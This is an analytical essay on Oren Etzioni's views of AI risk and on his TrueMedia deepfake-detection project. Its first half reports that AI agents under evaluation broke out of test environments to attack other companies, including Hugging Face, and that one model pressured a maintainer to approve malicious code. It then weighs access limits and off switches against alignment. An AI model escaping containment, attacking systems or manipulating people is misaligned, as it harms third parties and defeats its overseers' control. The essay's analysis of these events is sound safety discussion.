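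Etzioni had already argued against a moratorium in his 2017 lecture. China had declared that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and he thought the US would slow down "at our peril." Cascade PBS's *Living With Artificial Intelligence with Oren Etzioni* (2023) reports that at a Seattle festival on May 6, 2023, he did not want to rush sweeping new regulations and thought regulators should concentrate on enforcing existing laws. His bigger concern was keeping AI away from bad actors. These views suggest that he had little sympathy for a pause, but they don't show what he thought of the extinction statement, which came out later that month.

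By December he wanted "strong regulations" against AI-made misinformation in elections. He also told GeekWire that the consolidation of power in AI was "a huge risk", and that he hoped open-source models would offset it. In both interviews, the dangers he talked about came from what people and companies might choose to do with AI.

### Murphy's Law of AI

Early in 2026, Etzioni was still describing AI agents as tools. He told a business audience near Seattle that they were "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf," according to GeekWire. He also thought they were unreliable, since an agent might save a user an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

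Between July 21 and August 6, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI they were testing had broken into other companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed that models it was testing had tried to do the same. The systems were trying to succeed in an evaluation, and the attacks were an unexpected way to do it.

Etzioni replied in August with a GeekWire column, "Murphy's Law of AI". The law is that "anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong." He had used the phrase in 2018 with a milder example, in which an assistant asked to free up disk space might delete the only copy of a user's Ph.D. thesis, because an AI pursues the goal it is given whether or not the user likes the implications. He therefore thinks nobody should be surprised by the break-ins, which required only "an imperfect boundary and a scoreboard."

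He can fairly claim to have foreseen this, at least in outline. But his 2018 explanation, that AI lacked common sense, fits the new cases less well, since at least one of the models worked out on its own that its target was real.

The usual remedy is better alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match its makers' intentions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted Claude to reach the point in 2026 where it "almost never" violated the spirit of its constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants it to behave. Etzioni answered that "almost never" is not a safety property. If agents behave properly 99.9% of the time and carry out millions of tasks a day, they still commit thousands of violations a day. He also asked to what, and to whom, an AI should be aligned. Alignment also doesn't stop people from removing a model's safety training.

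Etzioni would rather restrict what an agent can access than rely on its goals, an approach he calls "bounded autonomy". Software that the model doesn't control has to enforce the limits. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude treated this as true, but it did have access. Etzioni's alternative is to actually give the agent no internet access. He compares this to electricity, which nobody tried to align. Instead, each circuit in a house has a breaker that cuts the power whatever the reason for the surge.

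Etzioni is right that access limits would help, and the Anthropic case is a good example. He is less convincing when he treats them as a substitute for alignment. No boundary holds every time, so his arithmetic applies to boundaries too and supports having both safeguards. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and misbehave in 0.1% of them, they commit 1,000 violations, and limits that catch 99.9% of those let one through. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, because an agent that is trying to get out will look for the weak spot. In the Anthropic case, the model that recognized a real target stopped the attack of its own accord after the boundary had failed, though later than Anthropic wanted.

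The comparison with electricity has the same weakness. An AI agent may well search for a gap in its limits, as Murphy's Law of AI itself implies, but a power surge does not search for a circuit without a breaker. Designing limits for AI is therefore more like securing a building against burglars than wiring it.

Limits also make agents less useful. Etzioni concedes this, and notes that the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, to measure what they could do. The institute now says such access must be justified, not assumed. A bigger problem is the bad actors Etzioni worried about in 2023, since anyone who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computers decides what it can access. He raises this as an objection to alignment, but it applies equally to access limits, and he had hoped for more open models.

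### The off switch

In his 2017 essay, Etzioni also called for an "impregnable 'off switch'" on any AI. In the column, he addresses two objections to it, starting with the fear that AI will talk people out of using the switch. In the institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute said the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Etzioni concludes that we need better technical barriers.

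The other objection is that AI will act faster than people can react. Etzioni replies that stock markets do too, which is why their circuit breakers trip automatically.

This is a good answer on speed. He also says that both objections, in their extreme form, assume that AI is omnipotent, and "AI is not God." But a chess program is far from omnipotent and will still beat you every time. The objections require only an AI that is better at getting past safeguards than we are at building them, which is what worried Bostrom.

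### Is this still the calculator argument?

Etzioni's two positions are technically consistent. By autonomy he meant in 2014 that a system has purposes of its own, and the systems that broke into companies got their goal from people. But the lack of autonomy no longer offers the reassurance it did in 2014, when he gave it as the reason AI would not exterminate us. He now warns that a weapon with a list of targets may add to the list because that is the fastest way to finish it, and such a weapon needs no purposes of its own either. Murphy's Law of AI is very close to the objection that LessWrong readers raised in 2014 with their example of the trains that must run on time.

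He has also used the word "autonomy" in two ways. In the 2017 lecture he said that computer viruses are dangerous because of their autonomy. A virus has no purposes, so he meant that it can act and spread without a person directing each step. "Bounded autonomy" uses the word in this looser way, since the agent "still chooses its own route." In that sense, his old warning that the danger lies in autonomy, not intelligence, has held up rather well, because the trouble began when companies let capable models act.

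But he had also called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal", meaning that a system could have a lot of one and little of the other. That claim has not held up well, because a strong agent may escape confinement that would hold a weak one, and its intelligence then gives it more freedom to act. Etzioni himself now writes that "the more capable AI gets, the more can go wrong."

### Rogue AI or human error?

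That fall Etzioni debated AI risk with Max Tegmark in a New York Post video. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. According to Etzioni's *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, published on October 11, they disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error was to blame for the OpenAI breakout, but both thought that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should have no more access than it needs.

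Etzioni and Tegmark had got on more easily in a joint radio interview in 2017. KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?* introduced them as two experts with an optimistic view. Etzioni said that people were really afraid and shouldn't be, and Tegmark wanted "more focus on the upside". Both feared AI weapons, which Tegmark thought governments could ban as they had banned biological weapons.

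Tegmark was much more alarmed by the summer of 2026. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he described AI systems with "goals on their own that they can actively go out and pursue". He granted that the incident had done no enormous harm, but called it a "canary in the coal mine" because the companies say they want to build superintelligence, and the smarter species usually ends up in charge. He wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug companies and restaurants do, and he wants a ban on AI that improves itself without human involvement. He also has an answer to Etzioni's old worry about China. He argued that the Chinese government likes to be in control and will not let a company build something that could overthrow it.

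Both sides are partly right about the breakout. People at OpenAI set the task and built the environment that failed to contain the agents, so there was human error. But no one told the agents to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They came up with that step themselves, which is what alarms Tegmark. Whether the breakout is called human error matters less than whether competent engineers can keep containing agents as they become more capable, because Etzioni's remedy is enough only if they can.

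Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two. They have long argued that people should treat AI as a normal technology and address its specific risks one at a time. Like Etzioni, they see the break-ins primarily as a security failure. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that spending an extra dollar on controlling agents does more good than spending it on aligning them. But they do not think control is a solved problem, and they expect control methods to keep up only if companies invest in improving them. They are "cautiously optimistic" about that.

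They also find it encouraging that the misbehavior was discovered while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. That is some comfort, but an agent that was good at hiding its misbehavior might not have been detected.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Etzioni's 2017 rule that companies should be liable for what their agents do, but they want policymakers to clarify this liability. In 2018 Etzioni thought a well-developed body of law already covered such cases. His own column strengthens the argument for liability, because negligence depends largely on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. If anything AI can do wrong it will do wrong, as he argues there, no company can claim the harm was unforeseeable.

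Kapoor and Narayanan admit to mistakes of their own. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. They also paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are developing and testing a model, which is a problem for Etzioni and Tegmark as well. These break-ins happened during testing, so standards that apply only when a company releases a product would not have prevented them. Neither would the rules Etzioni proposed in 2018, which covered AI products but not research. If he now believes companies can't regulate themselves, someone else has to check how they run their tests, and that means regulating at least some of the research.

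## What did Etzioni's deepfake project do, and what did it find?

Etzioni has usually worried more about people misusing AI than about AI causing harm on its own, and he has done more about forgery than about any other misuse. In March 2019 he published an essay in Harvard Business Review, "How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?", warning that AI would make convincing fakes cheap to produce. He proposed digital signatures as the remedy. Whoever makes a recording signs the file with a secret key, and anyone else can use a matching public key to check who signed it and whether the file has changed since, even by a single pixel.

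With signatures, nobody has to spot the fake. People can trust what a source they know has signed and be wary of everything else. But this works only once honest people sign nearly everything. Until then, an unsigned video may be a forgery or a real video that nobody signed.

In 2023 Etzioni turned to detecting deepfakes. He said in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024* that he had gone to a meeting with President Biden in the summer of 2023 to pitch an exciting idea and had come out "very scared about deepfakes." He looked for detectors, programs that estimate whether AI made or altered a piece of media. Intelligence agencies and large corporations had them, but election officials did not.

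Etzioni's fear had as much to do with the timing of elections as with the technology. Price (2024), in *Q&A*, reports that he told the journalist Katherine Long in an interview that about two billion people would be voting in 2024. Many of the elections were close enough that fakes might affect the result, by swaying voters or discouraging them from voting. There is also little time to correct a fake that appears in the last few days before a vote. In December 2023 he said in Fortune (2023) that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" and was "completely terrified." He imagined footage of Biden being rushed to a hospital, or of bombings that never occurred. He added that he couldn't prove any of this and hoped to be wrong.

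### TrueMedia's one year

Etzioni's team began building a detector that same month, and he announced the nonprofit TrueMedia.org in January 2024. Camp.org, the foundation of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp, funded it. *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024) argued that disinformation had once required a well-funded state, but cheap AI tools now created "the potential for disinformation terrorism."

The service opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April and to everyone in September. *TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public* (2024) presented this as the first time the public had easy access to such technology, which was an exaggeration, since the free DeepFake-o-Meter, described in University at Buffalo's *UB's DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), had been taking uploads since the previous November. The Buffalo tool received about 6,300 submissions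 in its first ten months, while TrueMedia had analyzed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips by the time it closed, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). The fakes TrueMedia identified included a recording of Kamala Harris saying that Tim Walz was not her first choice and a picture of Disney World under floodwater.

Users lost access to the service after January 13, 2025. Etzioni told GeekWire that it was expensive to run, that he had always meant it as a project for 2024, and that turning it into a business would not have fit its charter. It isn't clear that a business would have had customers. Aerin Kim, who led the machine-learning team, recalls a pilot with a leading social media company whose budget was surprisingly small. In *From Deepfake Detection to AI Video Generation*, Kim explains that deepfakes often increase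 engagement, and that the platforms already had users who would check facts for free.

TrueMedia then gave its code away. *Open source release* (2025) allowed anyone to use it, even commercially. But a week later, *TrueMedia.org ML Models Collection* said the team had not yet shared the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because it was still working out how to prevent misuse. Without the weights, anyone who wants a working detector has to train one. The caution makes sense, since a forger with a copy of a detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. The risk of misuse is also the standard argument against open models, which Etzioni had hoped would counter the concentration of power in AI.

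Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute took over the project in December 2025. Camp.org still supports it, and TrueMedia was inviting people to request access to a test version.

### From link to verdict

TrueMedia's service handled a submission roughly like this:

1. A user pasted a link, uploaded a file, or tagged TrueMedia's bot under a post on X. If somebody had already submitted the same item, the service returned the stored answer at once.
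2. Otherwise, a program called MediaRes fetched the image, video or audio from the post. This was harder than it sounds, because every platform embeds media in its own way and many try to block automated downloads.
3. The service ran the file through a set of detectors, typically ten or more. Some were TrueMedia's own, and others belonged to partner companies such as Hive and Reality Defender.
4. The detectors voted, with each one's confidence taken into account. Etzioni came up with this method himself. A red verdict meant that the service was fairly sure the item was fake, and a yellow one meant that it couldn't tell.
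5. Human analysts checked the answer afterwards.

In Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024), the interviewer submitted a fake video of Florida governor Ron DeSantis dropping out of the Republican primary. Five models examined his voice and five examined his face, and the verdict was "highly suspicious." The automatic part of the analysis took a minute or two.

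Using many detectors helps because they check for different things. One of TrueMedia's video models analyzed individual frames. Two others compared frames over time, because a fake can look fine in every frame and still move wrongly. One audio detector transcribed the speech and used a language model to assess whether the words were plausible, without analyzing the sound of the voice.

The service checked only whether AI had made or altered something. Etzioni chose this limit to keep TrueMedia out of political arguments. The service would therefore correctly label a genuine video of a riot as real even when a false date in the caption made it misleading.

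### How accurate was it?

Etzioni said in June 2024, and again that fall, that the service was "well above 90%" accurate on media that users had found online, a figure that TrueMedia measured itself. For video, Kim reports accuracy above 90%, precision of about 92% and recall of about 75%. This means that about 92% of the videos flagged as fake were fake, but the models missed about one fake in four.

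A detector can miss a quarter of the fakes and still be more than 90% accurate if most of the videos it checks are real. Kim's three numbers can all be correct only if fewer than about a third of the test videos were fake. If half had been fake, the detector's accuracy would have been about 86%.

The mix of real and fake items matters even more for false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real items. It flags 45 fakes and 95 real items, so only about a third of its 140 alarms are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 items were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 real items, and 90% of its alarms would be correct.

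TrueMedia was probably closer to the second case, because people mostly submit things they already suspect are fake. At Buffalo, users suspected that nearly 90% of what they uploaded was fake. A social network that scanned every post would be closer to the first case, or worse. Many of the videos it flagged as fake would be real, and a politician caught on one could use the false label to deny it.

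### Testing detectors on the real thing

TrueMedia's users had also collected a good test for detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Etzioni co-authored, is a set of media that people submitted to TrueMedia or flagged on X as possibly manipulated in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. About 47% of the videos, 39% of the audio clips and 61% of the images are fake.

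Seven people labeled the items. They looked for the original source, read professional fact-checks and watched for signs such as lips that didn't match the sound. They threw out anything they couldn't decide on, which presumably removed some of the hardest cases. They also dropped images and videos without realistic faces.

The team then tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and 22 commercial ones from companies that worked with TrueMedia. It scored the open-source detectors mainly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

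| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open detectors, average AUC on earlier tests | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Open detectors, average AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Best open detector after retraining, accuracy | 75% | 86% | under 70% |
| Best commercial detector, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82–86% |

Detectors that had been almost perfect in the laboratory performed close to chance on media people were actually sharing. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual video scores they list work out to a fall of 41%.

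The team blames the earlier tests, many of which used outdated forgery methods and showed mostly faces. Retraining supports this explanation. When the team trained the open detectors on 60% of the new data and tested them on the rest, the video and audio models improved a lot. Two of the video models had been about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora, and retraining cut that gap to about 5%. The retrained models came close to the commercial ones, so the companies' advantage may come mostly from better training data.

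Other weaknesses remained after retraining. The video models still performed poorly when only some of the faces in a clip were fake, or when the forger had changed an object instead of a face. Audio models were about 18% less accurate and missed many more fakes when music was playing, which is a serious problem because anyone can add music.

The image results also show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. One open detector flagged nearly every image as fake and still scored 63% accuracy, because most of the images were fake. The commercial image detector with the highest AUC missed 29% of the fakes, although 99% of the images it flagged were fake.

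No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, the paper's lower bound for human experts. That bound is weakly supported because nobody tested the experts on items whose true origin was known. The head of the labeling team rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first labeler on 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images, but both could have been wrong on items where they agreed. Some of the labelers' advantage also came from searching the web for the original, which the detectors couldn't do. The audio comparison is biased in favor of the commercial products, because the labelers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide whether a clip was fake.

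Etzioni's claim of more than 90% could still be true, because the paper tested detectors one at a time, and he said that TrueMedia's combined vote was substantially more accurate than any single model. That's plausible, since models that check for different things make different mistakes. But the paper doesn't give a score for the combined vote, so the only support for the 90% figure is still TrueMedia's own claim.

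Kim came to think that detection was the wrong place to spend money, because catching fakes after they spread takes many models and constant retraining, while marking media at creation is much cheaper. Etzioni had proposed something similar in 2019. Kim was also pessimistic about getting anyone to mark their media, and described C2PA, the main technical standard for recording where media came from, as stagnant and without real incentives for companies to comply. That may be too harsh, since Google and OpenAI both joined the standard's steering committee in 2024. But even a widely used standard wouldn't mark fakes made with software that ignores it.

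### Did the tsunami come?

A month before the 2024 US election, an interviewer at the Madrona conference suggested to Etzioni that the expected deepfakes had mostly not appeared. He agreed that there had been no flood of them, but thought that counting fakes was the wrong measure. One fake video of Kamala Harris, which Elon Musk shared, had tens of millions of views. Etzioni also warned his audience against judging by what they had seen themselves, because many fakes circulated on Telegram, or in Russian or Persian, and were aimed at other people.

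He thought a fake could do damage even if nobody believed it. He said that campaigns are partly about branding and that a picture of Harris with communist symbols might hurt her brand even though viewers could see it was fake.

Etzioni's best example of a fake that mattered was an audio clip released just before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a pro-European candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The candidate lost. Etzioni called the clip "arguably one of the key factors" but did not say that it decided the result, and the candidate might have lost without it.

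In the same conversation, he said he didn't know whether the chance of serious interference was 1 in 1,000 or 5%, and that "we just need to be ready." This is a sensible argument, but he had called it silly in 2020 when other people made it about superintelligence. He could reply that deepfakes already existed.

After the election, Etzioni acknowledged to GeekWire in January 2025 that "there wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about." There had been plenty of deepfakes, but fewer than he expected. He still thought society was unprepared for a large, coordinated attack.

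Independent evidence supports his view of 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, drawn from a worldwide collection by the magazine WIRED. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and judged that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The collection was incomplete, but Meta, which has an interest in good news, also reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. Among other uses of AI, Woolley (2026), in *Os reais perigos da IA para a democracia*, describes chatbots that imitated politicians and cartoon avatars that campaigns used to improve a candidate's image. Female candidates were the targets of fake intimate images, which can do a lot of harm without changing who wins.

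By early 2026 Etzioni was claiming victory, saying at an event GeekWire covered, "The last war, which was 2024, we won." A year earlier he had said that the attack did not materialize, which is different from defeating it. TrueMedia helped people check individual items, but there is no sign that it kept the number of fakes down.

He expected a different kind of attack next, what he calls a "denial of democracy attack", in which thousands of AI agents would flood congressional, mayoral and school board races with more coordinated fakes than any detector could handle. Worrying about local races seems sensible, because few reporters cover them and a small number of votes can decide them.

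In the 2026 midterms, campaigns used AI in a more ordinary way, to make ads. They spent $187 million promoting these ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

Only some of these ads are deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports on 220 videos that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group, had found by October 11. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others did what Etzioni had warned about in 2023 and showed a candidate "saying things that he or she never actually said." An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing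 in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI.

The spending figures show that campaigns no longer consider AI fakes too embarrassing to pay for, though not whether the ads changed any votes. Etzioni built TrueMedia to expose forgeries of uncertain origin, and a detector is less useful when the forger is a campaign running its own ad. His remark about branding has held up better than his warning of a tsunami. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, makes much the same point: voters may recognize an ad as AI and be influenced by it anyway. A disclosure requirement, in the spirit of Etzioni's 2017 rule that AI must identify itself, would cost far less than running ten detectors on every video, but it wouldn't solve that problem either.
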